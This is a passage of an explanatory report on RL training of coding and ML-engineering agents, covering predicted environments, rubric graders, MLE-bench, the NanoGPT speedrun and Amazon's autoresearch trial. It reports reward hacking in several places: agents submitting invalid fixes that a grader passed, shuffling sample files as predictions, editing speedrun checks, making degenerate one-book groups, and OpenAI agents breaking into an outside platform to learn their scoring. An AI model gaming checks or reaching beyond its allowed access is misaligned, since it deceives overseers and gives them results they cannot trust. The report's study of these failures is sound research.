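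They compared the predictions with real execution. A fixed coding agent solved 68.4% of bugs when it saw real output and 60.2% when it saw output from the better of their two predictors. The best test-predicting model agreed with the real tests 77% of the time. Its published error figures imply that it passed about 27.5% of bad fixes and failed about 19.3% of good ones. By Gupta and Joshi's formula,

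J = 1 − 0.275 − 0.193 ≈ 0.53

so a model would learn at about half the normal speed if these errors were random.

That was accurate enough to produce useful training examples. A coding model that imitated 5,700 attempts made in SWE-World solved 52.2% of bugs in real tests, compared with 51.4% for one that imitated the same number made in real containers. In the main experiment, imitation raised a model's score from 6.2% to 52.0%, and RL inside SWE-World then raised it to 55.0%. Most of the improvement came from imitating stronger agents, which is less sensitive to a bad grader than RL is.

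### How a predicted environment goes wrong

The most troublesome errors are ones the agent can't see. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on 400 actions in 167 software environments, such as a system for managing investment funds. Each model received all the stored data and the code for the action, then had to predict the reply and every change to the data. The models were almost always right about the data when an action changed nothing, but they were right only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. When it changed exactly five things, no model was right more than 4% of the time.

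When an agent cancels an order in a simulated shop, the simulator may confirm the cancellation but fail to return the item to stock. The agent sees a normal reply and continues, though the shop's records are now wrong. For four of the seven models, between 50% and 64% of the failures on actions with three or more changes came with a correct reply.

The test was strict, since the models answered without extended reasoning and some values, such as the exact time of an action, were impossible to predict. But even a simulator that updates its data correctly 95% of the time would make 20 updates in a row without a mistake only about 36% of the time.

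SWE-World largely avoids this problem by keeping the real files. A wrong prediction can mislead the agent but can't corrupt the code, and the agent can often recover by running another check. A wrong verdict at the end is harder to recover from. Having the output predictor reason first made little difference to the agent's results, but in a small-scale comparison, reasoning raised the test predictor's accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%.

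Replacing a container with a prediction also brings back the sim-to-real gap. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) proposes borrowing robotics' methods for this problem and divides the gap into four parts: what the agent observes, what it can do, how the environment responds and how the agent is rewarded. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the gap is still substantial and that agents can learn habits that work only in the synthetic environment.

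The time saved also depends on how long the real step takes. When an agent already spends most of its time generating text, as in the bug-fixing runs by Chen, Cheang and Patel, replacing the container with a second language model only adds more text to generate. Prediction would save far more time on a command that takes hours, but people usually run such commands because they can't guess the result.

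### Grading finished work without tests

Judging work can be easier than doing it. Someone who couldn't write a program can still notice that it ignores half of a request. A grading model can also have information that the agent lacked, and it can answer a series of narrow questions instead of deciding all at once whether the work is good.

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had a strong model explore a repository and write a rubric, meaning a list of criteria, for each bug. One criterion might name the class that needs a new method, and another might forbid weakening existing tests. A second model then marks each criterion as met or not met, without running anything:

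score = total weight of criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

The weights run from 1 for a minor point to 3 for an essential one. A fix that meets two essential criteria and misses a minor one scores 6 ÷ 7, or about 0.86. When one fix passes the real tests and another fails them, the passing fix gets the higher rubric score about 89% of the time. Raghavendra and colleagues used rubrics to choose among 16 attempts at each bug. The chosen attempts solved 40.6% of bugs, compared with 22.6% for random choices and 33.6% for choices based on tests that the same strong model had written.

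Rubrics can also catch faults that tests miss. A reviewing model examined fixes that passed the real tests but scored badly on the rubric, and judged 54% of the rubric's objections useful. Many of these objections were to fixes that hid a symptom without removing its cause. The other 46% were mostly unhelpful, for example because the rubric required one particular way of fixing the bug.

The costs are less one-sided than they might seem. Writing a rubric cost $0.245 per bug and writing tests cost $0.499, but grading an attempt cost $0.003 with the rubric and only $0.001 with the tests. The totals are equal when

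0.245 + 0.003 × N = 0.499 + 0.001 × N

which gives N = 127 attempts. The rubric was cheaper for choosing among 16 attempts, but a company that practises on the same bug several hundred times could pay less with tests. Rubrics are therefore most useful when good tests are hard to write, and less useful as a way to save on running them.

Choosing the best finished attempt is also an easier job than providing the reward for RL. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a grader that reads the entire record of an attempt and estimates the probability that the fix works. They then combined it with real tests:

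reward = 1 + grader's score if the tests pass; grader's score if they fail

(Unfinished attempts lost a further 0.5.) Since the grader's score lies between 0 and 1, a failing attempt can never earn more than a passing one. But if every attempt in a group fails, the grader can still rank them, whereas tests alone would give the model nothing to learn from. Combining the two raised the model's success rate to 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. With the grader alone, the model improved faster at first but then levelled off, probably because of the grader's mistakes.

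Another grader was almost as good at picking the best attempt, but training with it collapsed. Its scores were badly calibrated. When a well-calibrated grader scores a group of attempts at 0.9, about 90% of them are correct. This one often gave high scores to failures and low scores to successes. Good calibration required a lot of data. A grader trained on 500 examples had about seven times the calibration error of one trained on 100,000. The labels for those examples came from real tests, so a learned grader can reduce the number of real test runs, but many are needed first to train it.

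### SERA: learning from loosely checked examples

Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, used an even rougher check. They work mainly at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, and wanted a method that a small team could afford. It has four steps:

1. A teacher model receives a random function from a repository and a vague instruction to fix some type of problem near it. It makes a change.
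2. The teacher writes a description of that change, as a programmer would for a pull request.
3. The teacher starts again with only the description and tries to reproduce the change.
4. A program compares the two changes line by line.

The last step calculates

r = lines of the first change that also appear in the second ÷ lines in the first change

If the first change has 10 lines and the second contains 6 of them, r is 0.6. A typical rule might keep attempts with r of at least 0.5. This check doesn't run tests or use a model to judge the result. A smaller student model then learns by imitating the teacher's attempts.

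Shen and colleagues' method took about $2,000, or 40 days on one GPU, to train a coding model that outperformed earlier ones whose code, data and weights were all public. Their best model solved 49.5% of bugs in a standard test. SkyRL-Agent, which used RL on the same starting model, solved 39.4%, and Shen and colleagues estimate that their method matches that score at 1/26 of the cost.

Shen and colleagues' experiments suggest that the students benefited mainly from the teacher's way of working and that the check contributed little, so the results are weak evidence that a rough check is good enough for training. Students trained on attempts with r = 0, where the second change matched none of the first, did about as well as students trained on perfect matches, for up to 7,400 examples. Shen and colleagues suggest that students can learn from even a wrong attempt how to search a codebase and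 turn an intention into an edit. When they removed the teacher's written reasoning from the examples, the student's success rate fell from 41% to 23%.

RL can't ignore the check in the same way, because the score determines which of its own attempts the model learns to repeat. A model could also easily exploit line overlap as a reward, since the formula doesn't penalise extra lines. SERA therefore shows that imitation can work without that feedback when there is a better model to copy. An interviewee similarly told Barber and Denain that imitation is more practical when good attempts are easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to get. A company training the strongest model has no better one to copy, and Shen and colleagues accept that RL may be the only way to make progress in that case.

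### When the score rises but the work gets no better

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grading model's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

A grader's random errors average out, but training can raise the score by exploiting the grader's bias, for example by making answers longer if it prefers long ones. A consistent grader can therefore still be a poor one. In the rubric study by Raghavendra and colleagues, the grading model gave the same verdict on 98% of criteria when run five times, but any wrong verdicts it repeated would be easier for the model in training to learn.

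SWE-World reports this happening with a test predictor that gave its verdict without reasoning first. After about 20 training steps, the agent's attempts became much shorter. It had learned to submit quick, invalid fixes that the predictor wrongly passed.

The clearest measurements come from written answers to medical and scientific questions. In Yang, Guo and colleagues' *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a cheap model graded every answer during training, and a stronger model that cost 20 times as much regularly graded answers to a separate set of questions. On the medical questions, both graders' scores rose at first. The stronger grader's scores peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell, while the cheap grader's scores kept rising to 72%. On the scientific questions, the stronger grader's scores fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. A company that tracked only the cheap grader's scores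 would have continued training and made its model worse.

A better grader helps considerably. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models to check the criteria that a grader judged a model had newly learned to satisfy. With a weak grader on medical questions, the share that all three judged unmet rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak grader often accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistake, but about a seventh as many.

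A rubric can be incomplete even when the grader applies it perfectly. Judges who used the rubric preferred the answers of the model trained with the strong grader, but judges without it preferred the original model's. Because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things, the trained model covered more of the listed points, but its answers became less accurate, less relevant and more long-winded.

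Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the model couldn't rely on any one of them. On the scientific questions, the final score was about 53% instead of 46%, still well below the peak. *RubricArmor* (2026) adds a complementary step, repairing faulty criteria before training begins. A company can also check the cheap grader during training by having a judge that costs 20 times as much grade one attempt in 20. This only doubles the total grading bill, and the company can stop training when the two graders' scores diverge.

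These experiments used fairly small models and single written answers, so they don't show how quickly the same thing would happen on week-long projects. More capable agents may look for the grading rules. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into an outside platform during an evaluation, and METR found that they did so mainly to learn how they were being scored. Checking the strongest models is also harder. Yang and Mahmoud's teams could detect the problem because their judges were much stronger than the models they were training. A company training its best model has no stronger judge, so it has to rely on real tests, human experts or giving the judge more time and information than the model had.

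## Machine-learning competitions, where every attempt trains a model

The organiser of a machine-learning competition holds the correct answers and can always score a finished entry against them. Producing the entry is the slow part, because an agent first has to train a model on the competition's data. Every attempt therefore includes at least one experiment, and a good attempt usually includes many.

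### How a competition becomes a benchmark

Kaggle is a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. An organiser might publish thousands of photographs of leaves labelled by species, along with others whose labels stay secret. Competitors train a model on the labelled photographs and submit its predictions for the rest. Kaggle ranks the entries on a leaderboard and awards gold, silver and bronze medals to the best.

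MLE-bench (2024) tests AI agents on 75 past competitions. The agent reads the competition's description and writes a program that prepares the data, trains a model and saves its predictions. A grader compares the predictions with the hidden answers and looks up which medal, if any, the score would have earned against the human entrants. Most experiments use MLE-bench Lite, a set of 22 easier competitions, where one extra medal raises the medal rate by about 4.5 percentage points.

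The grading is quick, but the agent needs to run its program repeatedly to find out which changes help. Zhou and colleagues timed programs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for 60 MLE-bench tasks, and the average run took 196 seconds. The tests for a bug fix, by comparison, often finish in seconds. The MLE-bench tasks contain about 4.09 million examples on average, and a program has to process them, train on them and make predictions before it returns a score.

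Serious entries probably take longer than that average, because a weaker model often uses a simple method that trains quickly. *MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) allows its agent up to 12 hours and 3,000 steps per competition. *AceGRPO* (2026) calls the wait for feedback on a full attempt "prohibitive" for RL.

### Artificial competitions with tiny datasets

Zhou and colleagues at Meta shortened the wait by using less data. Their system, SandMLE, generates artificial competitions with only 50 to 200 examples each.

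Throwing away most of an existing competition's data would ruin the scoring, because human competitors earned their places on the leaderboard with the full training and test sets. If a gold medal required 95% accuracy with 200,000 photographs, that accuracy might be impossible with 150, however good the program. Every attempt could then fall below every medal threshold, leaving the model little to learn from. Cutting the data also creates no new tasks, and RL needs a variety of them.

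SandMLE instead builds each task from scratch, using language models in four roles. In one example, it started from a competition to identify animals in 196,157 photographs:

1. A "data strategist" reduced the competition to its structure, which was an image problem with 23 very unevenly distributed categories. It moved this structure to a new subject, road damage seen from a moving vehicle, and added motion blur to make the task harder. It also wrote a hidden rule linking features of each image to its correct label.
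2. A "developer" wrote a program that drew 147 artificial images and labelled them according to the rule. The images came in short sequences, with more blur in each successive frame. The program also trained several simple models on the data, and their results set the thresholds for medals.
3. An "operations engineer" wrote the grader. It used a measure that gives rare types of damage as much weight as common ones, with gold at 0.68 and silver at 0.55.
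4. A "technical writer" produced the competition description, leaving out the rule and the hidden answers.

Programs that crashed went back to the model that wrote them. A final check removed tasks whose thresholds made no sense, such as a silver threshold harder to reach than gold. Of 1,200 initial ideas, 912 remained, and Zhou and colleagues trained on 848 of them. The average run took 14.3 seconds, which was more than 13 times faster than on the original tasks and fast enough for ordinary on-policy RL on complete attempts.

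### Rewarding progress towards a medal

Faster runs don't help if nearly every attempt gets the same score. SandMLE therefore gives credit for each milestone an attempt reaches.

| Milestone | Reward added | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the required format at every step | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Produces a valid file of predictions | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Beats the median threshold | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Reaches bronze | 0.2 | 0.7 |
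| Reaches silver | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Reaches gold | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Zhou and colleagues compared the milestone reward with a sparse one that gave 0.1 for format and 0.9 for gold, with no credit for partial progress. Training compared only four attempts at a time. If none of them reached gold, their scores could differ only in formatting, so the model learned nothing about building better solutions. The largest model's medal rate on MLE-bench Lite was 13.6% before training. It was still 13.6% after training with the sparse reward, but 27.3% after training with milestones.

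The next table shows how many medals each model won in the 22 real competitions. The imitation column is for models trained to copy Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts at the 60 original tasks.

| Model | Before training | Imitation only | RL only | Imitation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

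Zhou and colleagues report that RL improved on imitation by 20.3% to 66.9%. In medals, that is a rise from five to six for the largest model and from three to five for the smallest. Differences this small could be partly luck, although all three models improved. The largest model also beat the median human entry in eight competitions instead of four, and produced valid predictions in all 22, up from 15.

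Results were less encouraging on a separate set of 62 competitions. With one agent program (the software that lets a model run code and see the results), the 30-billion-weight model went from outranking about 29% of human entrants to about 39%. With another, it improved only from 26% to 29%, and the 14-billion-weight model barely changed. The skills carry over from tiny artificial datasets to real ones, but how much they help depends on the agent program.

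### How quick solutions can dominate training

With full-size data, a company can still save time by updating the model as each machine returns a result. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026, first appeared in 2025) that fast programs can then have more influence on training than slow ones that score better, because they return results sooner and more often.

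They estimate the number of results from each kind of solution as

results = chance of choosing the solution × training time ÷ time per run

Suppose a model is equally likely to write a 10-second program and a 100-second program. In 1,000 seconds, the formula gives 50 results from the fast program and 5 from the slow one. If both earn the same advantage, the fast program has ten times as much influence on the model's training. Multiplying each update by the program's running time makes their influence equal, since 50 × 10 = 5 × 100.

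This happened on a task of predicting whether an online request for a free pizza succeeded. With ordinary RL, the model ended up writing only simple programs that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although a slower method it had tried earlier scored 0.65. In a comparison of the two training methods, the model trained with the correction found a slower technique that scored 0.67, while the one trained without it settled at 0.62.

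The formula holds if a fixed share of the machines works on each kind of solution. If each machine instead chooses again after every run, the two kinds produce equal numbers of results in the long run, and multiplying by time would favour the slow kind. The bias against slow solutions would then come mainly from time limits and from results that arrive too late to use. The size of the correction should therefore depend on how a company organises its training.

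On average, correcting for time improved the best solutions by only 3.85%, while partial credit improved them by 22.06%. To award partial credit, Yang and colleagues had a separate copy of the model insert messages such as "loaded data" into each program. A program without a valid solution scored −10, plus 0.1 for each message it printed, up to a maximum of −9.3 for all seven. A valid solution received its real score, usually between −1 and 1, so the model gained far more by solving the task than by collecting messages. The copy that inserted the messages didn't change during training, which also made cheating harder.

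With both changes, a model with 3 billion weights beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 8 of 12 competitions. But Yang and colleagues trained the model separately on each competition for one to three days, using eight GPUs, and reported the best of its 128 final attempts. The result shows that RL can find a good solution to one competition, but it gives little evidence about whether the model became better at machine learning in general.

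### Charging the model for time

Correcting the bias stops training from favouring speed by accident. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, favour it on purpose. Their method subtracts a charge for the time each program takes:

adjusted reward = performance score − (going reward rate × time used)

The going reward rate is an estimate of the reward per second the system could earn with the best kinds of solution it has found so far. Like an hourly wage, it can be used to estimate what the system gives up by spending time on one program instead of another.

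Suppose one program scores 0.80 in 10 seconds and another scores 0.84 in 100. If the method deducts 0.001 per second of running time, their adjusted rewards are 0.79 and 0.74, so training favours the fast program. If it deducts 0.0001 per second, the rewards are 0.799 and 0.83, so training favours the slow one. The method can therefore choose a slow experiment when the improvement in score outweighs the deduction for time.

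Penalizing programs for the time they use also creates a new way to cheat. A program that crashes on its first line uses almost no time, so it could score higher than a genuine attempt. Tian and Yang prevent this by counting every failed program as having used the full time limit and giving it a score of −10.

They trained a model with 4 billion weights on the 22 competitions in MLE-bench Lite and compared the average scores it reached in a fixed time. Penalizing time improved the scores by 19.2% on average, leaving out the competitions with the largest and smallest improvements. In a competition to identify who wrote horror stories, ordinary RL produced a program that trained 1,200 decision trees in 13 seconds. The new method produced a simpler program that took 5 seconds and made better predictions, with an error of 0.469 instead of 0.727. Both programs are far quicker than the average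 MLE-bench run that Zhou and colleagues measured, so this example provides little evidence about experiments that take hours.

Tian and Yang also report an 85.7% gain on NanoGPT, a challenge to train a small language model to a prediction error of 3.28 as fast as possible. The percentage refers to how far the error fell below that target. If ordinary RL had reached an error of 3.270, which is 0.010 below the target, an 85.7% gain would mean reaching about 3.261, or 0.019 below. The trained model only proposed changes, and a much stronger model wrote the code, so the experiment tested the trained model's choice of ideas more than its programming.

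### Learning after each experiment

The most successful of these projects kept real competition data and gave the model feedback before an attempt was over. Du and colleagues divide each attempt into windows. A window contains everything the agent does between one experimental result and the next, such as reading the data, editing the program and starting a run. All the decisions in the window share a reward based on that run:

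- −1 if the agent's program crashes, or −0.6 if it runs but produces nothing that can be scored
- −0.4 for a valid result below the medal threshold
- 1 for bronze or silver
- 2 for gold

A valid result also gains 0.2 if it beats the previous one and loses 0.2 if it is worse. The model can learn from these rewards while the attempt continues. The GPUs that update the model spent 39.3% of their time waiting for data, compared with 87.6% when training began only after attempts were complete.

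When the model is updated mid-attempt, part of the attempt is off-policy because an older version wrote it. Du and colleagues correct for this by comparing how likely the old and new versions were to write each token. They weight each token accordingly and ignore those for which the two probabilities differ too much. The medal rate was 65.2% without this correction and 72.7% with it.

The original model had 35 billion weights and won medals in 37.9% of competitions. Imitating stronger models raised this to 62.1%, and RL on windows then raised it to 72.7%. Two versions of RL that waited for the end of each attempt reached only 56.1% and 60.6%, slightly below the 62.1% they started from. Given the uncertainty, they may not have made the model worse, but they showed no sign of helping. Of the experiments on these competitions, this one gives the clearest evidence that slow feedback can prevent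 learning and that dividing an attempt at its natural checkpoints can solve the problem.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) divide the work even further in *Frontis-MA1*. They train their model on four separate skills: writing a first program, improving one, repairing one and combining two. Each attempt ends with a single run. They also update the model as soon as a group of runs finishes, which reduced the average training step from 97.0 minutes to 50.8. With the same search program, their training raised the medal rate from 39.4% to 60.6%.

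Hiding the answers did not stop the model from cheating. Each competition includes a sample file that shows the required format, and early versions of the model sometimes shuffled its contents and submitted them as predictions. The researchers added a second model that reads each program before it runs. If it detects cheating, the program gets −0.5 without running, which also saves machine time.

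Feedback based on short windows or single runs rewards immediate progress. Suppose an agent spends a run replacing its data-loading code. The score falls slightly, but the new code later makes it possible for a larger model to succeed. Du and colleagues' method still penalises that run for the drop.

### What tiny datasets leave out

SandMLE's results are good evidence that a model can learn basic engineering habits on datasets of 150 examples. These habits include loading data, fixing crashes, comparing methods and producing a valid file, all of which work much the same way with a million examples.

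Other skills depend on the size of the dataset or training run. With very little data, a simple model can match or beat a large neural network, so training on small datasets may teach the agent to prefer simple models. A program that handles 150 images can run out of memory with 200,000. Small tasks also give the agent no practice at spreading work over several GPUs, or at deciding after two hours whether to continue a run for another ten.

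The time limit makes this gap wider. During training, Zhou and colleagues stopped any run that reached 90 seconds and excluded the whole attempt from learning, so the agent never had a chance to learn when a long experiment is worthwhile. In the real competitions, it could use up to four hours per run.

Tiny test sets also make scores noisy. If 40 images are in the test set and a program's true accuracy is 80%, chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy by about six percentage points:

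√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.063

That can move an attempt across a medal threshold. Averaging out these random errors takes extra attempts, which use up some of the time the small dataset saved.

Zhou and colleagues tested their models on full-size competitions but didn't vary the size of the training datasets. An experiment with 150, 1,500 and 15,000 examples per task could show which skills improve with more data, especially if the final test included competitions where large models have an advantage. RL added one or two medals in SandMLE and a little over two in MLExpert, but comparing these results can't isolate the effect of dataset size because the projects used different starting models, rewards and agent programs.

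The models in all these experiments were fairly small, with 3 to 35 billion weights. In Du and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.6 Sol won medals in 77.3% of the competitions without their training. Smaller models may therefore be learning skills that the strongest ones already have, so the same training might help the strongest models less. But a stronger model may succeed often enough to learn from harder tasks on which a small one would always fail.

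Competitions also leave out part of a researcher's job, because the organiser has already chosen the question, the data and the measure of success. The *Frontis-MA1* paper acknowledges that its system is better at improving solutions than at judging which ideas deserve more work.

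## Speeding up the training of a small language model

The agents in those competitions mostly trained image classifiers and other specialised models. AI companies have more to gain from training language models faster, because they build each new generation of their systems by training language models. Greenblatt's example of a cheap research task was training a tiny language model on eight GPUs, and a public contest already sets almost exactly that task.

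### The NanoGPT speedrun

Entrants compete to train a language model in the shortest time on eight H100 GPUs. Training must continue until the model's prediction error on a fixed sample of web text falls to 3.28. The original model has 124 million weights, the same number as the smallest version of GPT-2, released in 2019. Entrants may change its structure, the way it learns and the code that runs on the GPUs.

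METR (2026) counted 77 speed records set by 36 people between May 2024 and March 2026. Together they cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. Fairly ordinary changes contributed a factor of about 21. One entrant, for example, gained 30% by adopting a newly released software library. Original ideas became more common later, when there was less existing research left to borrow. Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated none of the four as deep, but one agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a problem people had missed for months.

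In October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 by giving the model retrieved hints based on short sequences of tokens.

### An agent that runs its own experiments

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, built a simple program called autoresearch that lets an agent do this kind of work alone. It repeats four steps:

1. The agent reads the training code and earlier results, then edits the code.
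2. The program trains a small language model for five minutes.
3. It measures the model's error on text held back from training.
4. If the error has fallen, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it returns to the previous version.

*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped, about one in 35. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model. According to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, the time needed to match GPT-2's quality fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The agent had found that a missing multiplier left the model's attention too spread out and that several settings were poorly chosen.

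Karpathy thinks agents can improve any measure that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate", or that has a more efficient substitute, such as the result of training a smaller network. Allowing substitutes includes much more research, but using a smaller network depends on its results predicting those of the large one.

Autoresearch doesn't train the agent itself, but a company could turn the loop into an RL environment by using the fall in the small model's error as the score.

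### What agents achieved for $10,000

In July 2026, METR published a study comparing how much progress agents and people make on the speedrun for the same money. It defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the agent and a person would make equal progress. The agent makes more progress than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR first estimated how much it costs for people to improve the training time by 1%. Two experienced entrants recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together improved the time by 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. After adding a language model's estimates for the other records, METR settled on 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

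It then gave six models up to $10,000 and five days each, with 32 GPUs for experiments. The models started from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The table covers the two best.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement confirmed by re-testing | about 1.5% | about 1% |
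| Expenditure horizon | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| Horizon if people need only $1,000 per 1% | $120 | $160 |
| Horizon if people need $10,000 per 1% | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The last two rows show how much the horizon depends on an uncertain estimate of human effort. The confirmed improvements are more certain, and they equal about one or two typical human records.

Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR blames this partly on its own set-up, which encouraged the agents to run too many experiments by giving them constant access to the GPUs. One of the two people METR interviewed had spent about $3,000 on computing across 18 records, mostly using a single GPU. That person often looked through the trained model for something odd, such as a weight stuck at zero, before designing an experiment. Agents that chose their experiments as carefully might need far fewer of them, although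 METR doubts that cheaper experiments would have improved the agents' final results much.

The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70% of the two best models' changes good enough to merge into the shared code. Those changes accounted for 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer especially liked a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by timing each part of the training. Most of the other changes were "fiddling with knobs" and would be less useful for other models.

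The maintainer rejected changes that worked only because the target was known in advance, which is a mild form of reward hacking. One such change stopped updating part of the network when the error came within about 0.001 of the 3.28 target. Agents had cheated more openly in earlier versions of the task, so METR moved the timer and the error calculation into files the agents couldn't edit, and checked that each model started untrained.

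Newer models have done better on a related contest, which counts training steps instead of seconds. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents made about 10,000 runs over two weeks, using some 14,000 GPU-hours, and reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990. The human record later improved. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports that Claude Fable 5 then reached 2,726 steps, closing 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the human record. Opus 4.8 closed 39.4% and GPT-5.5 closed 8.1%. The models worked for different lengths of time: Fable 5 had 8.7 days and GPT-5.5 only 1.1. Even so, METR's modest results probably understate what agents could do by the end of 2026.

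### Why a two-minute experiment takes longer to trust

The same training code gives slightly different results each time it runs, because of chance and small differences between machines. This variation hardly mattered early in the contest, since a 30% gain is obvious. By March 2026, many of the remaining improvements were smaller than 1%.

Averaging several runs reduces the noise, but slowly. If a single result typically varies by 1%, the difference between two versions, each averaged over n runs, varies by

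1% × √(2 ÷ n)

An engineer might want a 0.5% improvement to be at least twice as large as this variation before accepting it, which takes 32 runs of each version. At 85 seconds a run, the 64 runs take about an hour and a half on one eight-GPU machine, or less if several machines share them. Confirming an improvement half as large takes four times as many runs. The 1% figure is only an illustration, but METR re-ran the agents' claimed improvements more than 40 times each.

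Searching through many ideas makes the problem worse. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution. With the same 1% noise and eight runs of each, the best of 650 variants with no real effect would typically look about 1.1% faster by luck, which is roughly the size of GPT-5.5's whole confirmed improvement. An agent that keeps its best result and builds on it can therefore collect a series of improvements that don't exist. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 did this, and their apparent gains disappeared when METR ran the final code again. A fresh set of runs exposes the error because a variant that was lucky the first time is no more likely than any other to be lucky again.

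Plesner and colleagues' experiment with reversed test results showed that RL is less vulnerable to this kind of noise. A company could therefore train a model on quick experiments that would be too noisy for choosing which change to adopt.

An AI model couldn't easily train on whole attempts like METR's. A group of 16 attempts would cost up to $160,000, and at the pace of Alibaba's largest training run, the model would go through about 76 updates during the five days each attempt lasted. Testing a single change with eight runs takes 11 minutes on one machine. Practice on single changes could teach a model to propose better changes, much as *Frontis-MA1* trains separate skills with one run each, but it wouldn't teach the model to plan five days of research.

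### When each experiment takes all night

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's use of autoresearch on its book recommendations for twelve weeks. The team ran more than 220 experiments on two systems with very different costs.

| | Finding related books | Sorting books into groups |
|---|---|---|
| Time per experiment | 9–19 hours on several GPUs | 6–52 minutes on one GPU |
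| Number of experiments | more than 60 | more than 150 |
| Score after manual work | 3.79% | 0.348 |
| Best score with agents | 6.90% | 0.735 |

The first score measures how often six suggested books include the customer's next purchase. The second measures how similar the books in each group are. Each experiment on the first system cost about 760 times as much as one on the second. If each of Karpathy's 700 experiments had taken 14 hours, running them one after another would have taken more than a year.

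The agents improved both systems substantially, and on the first they beat a version that had taken engineers four weeks. But the 6.90% score, 1.82 times the manual score, was the best result from 11 test dates. The average was 6.18%, or 1.63 times the manual score.

Ordinary mistakes wasted more time when experiments were slow. On the first system, 18% of experiments failed for technical reasons such as running out of memory. One bug left a job running on a single GPU for more than ten hours when several were available. Chandran and colleagues added a second agent to check code before each run, and it fixed 14 bugs the first time they used it. They didn't need this on the system with faster experiments, where the program could undo a bad change afterwards.

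The agents also forgot what they had learned. One made at least six attempts to train for 100 passes through the data, although its instructions said this had already failed. Others kept making tiny adjustments to an approach that had stopped improving. For the first system, Chandran and colleagues added an agent that suggested a new direction after five experiments with little progress. One suggestion, to change the model's input instead of the model itself, raised the score from 5.48% to 5.98% in three experiments. For the second system, people decided on new directions.

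Even on the cheap system, the agent could raise the score without improving the result. It learned to create very small groups, some with only one book, which made the result useless for browsing. The researchers added other measures, but no run met all three of their targets. They also had not yet confirmed that higher scores on either system led customers to better books. That requires a trial with real customers, however fast the experiments become.

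### Testing ideas on a ladder of model sizes

Chandran and colleagues re-tested the second system's main design changes on a larger dataset before keeping them. AI companies need to do something similar with language models because they can't afford to try every idea at full size. They use proxy experiments, which are small experiments meant to predict the result of a large, expensive one.

The savings are large. Training computation grows roughly with the number of weights multiplied by the amount of text. If a company increases both together, a model with a hundredth of the weights needs only a ten-thousandth of the computation:

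1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

Researchers can compare the old and new methods on a very small model, then repeat the comparison at several larger sizes. At each size, they calculate

gain = computation the old method needs ÷ computation the new method needs

for the same prediction error. A gain of 1.25 means the new method needs 20% less computation. If the gain holds steady or rises as the models grow, the idea moves up to a larger test. If it shrinks, the researchers can estimate whether anything will be left at full size.

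Checking a speedup takes more work than running the same code on a bigger model. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten alternatives to a standard training method on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. They found that earlier comparisons had often used poor settings for the standard method. Adjusting one setting in a common recipe could make training twice as fast, as large a speedup as had been claimed for many new methods.

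They also found that researchers can't safely stop a run early to save time. A method that is behind can overtake another near the end of training, when the model starts making smaller adjustments. A critic that judged half-finished runs could therefore choose the wrong method.

The best training settings also change with model size. Karpathy's nanochat project originally chose how much text to process between updates by testing a 12-layer model. According to its documentation, copied on Mintlify, a 26-layer model worked better with twice as much. A company that uses the same settings at every size may reject a good idea because the settings were wrong.

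### Muon: from a speedrun to very large models

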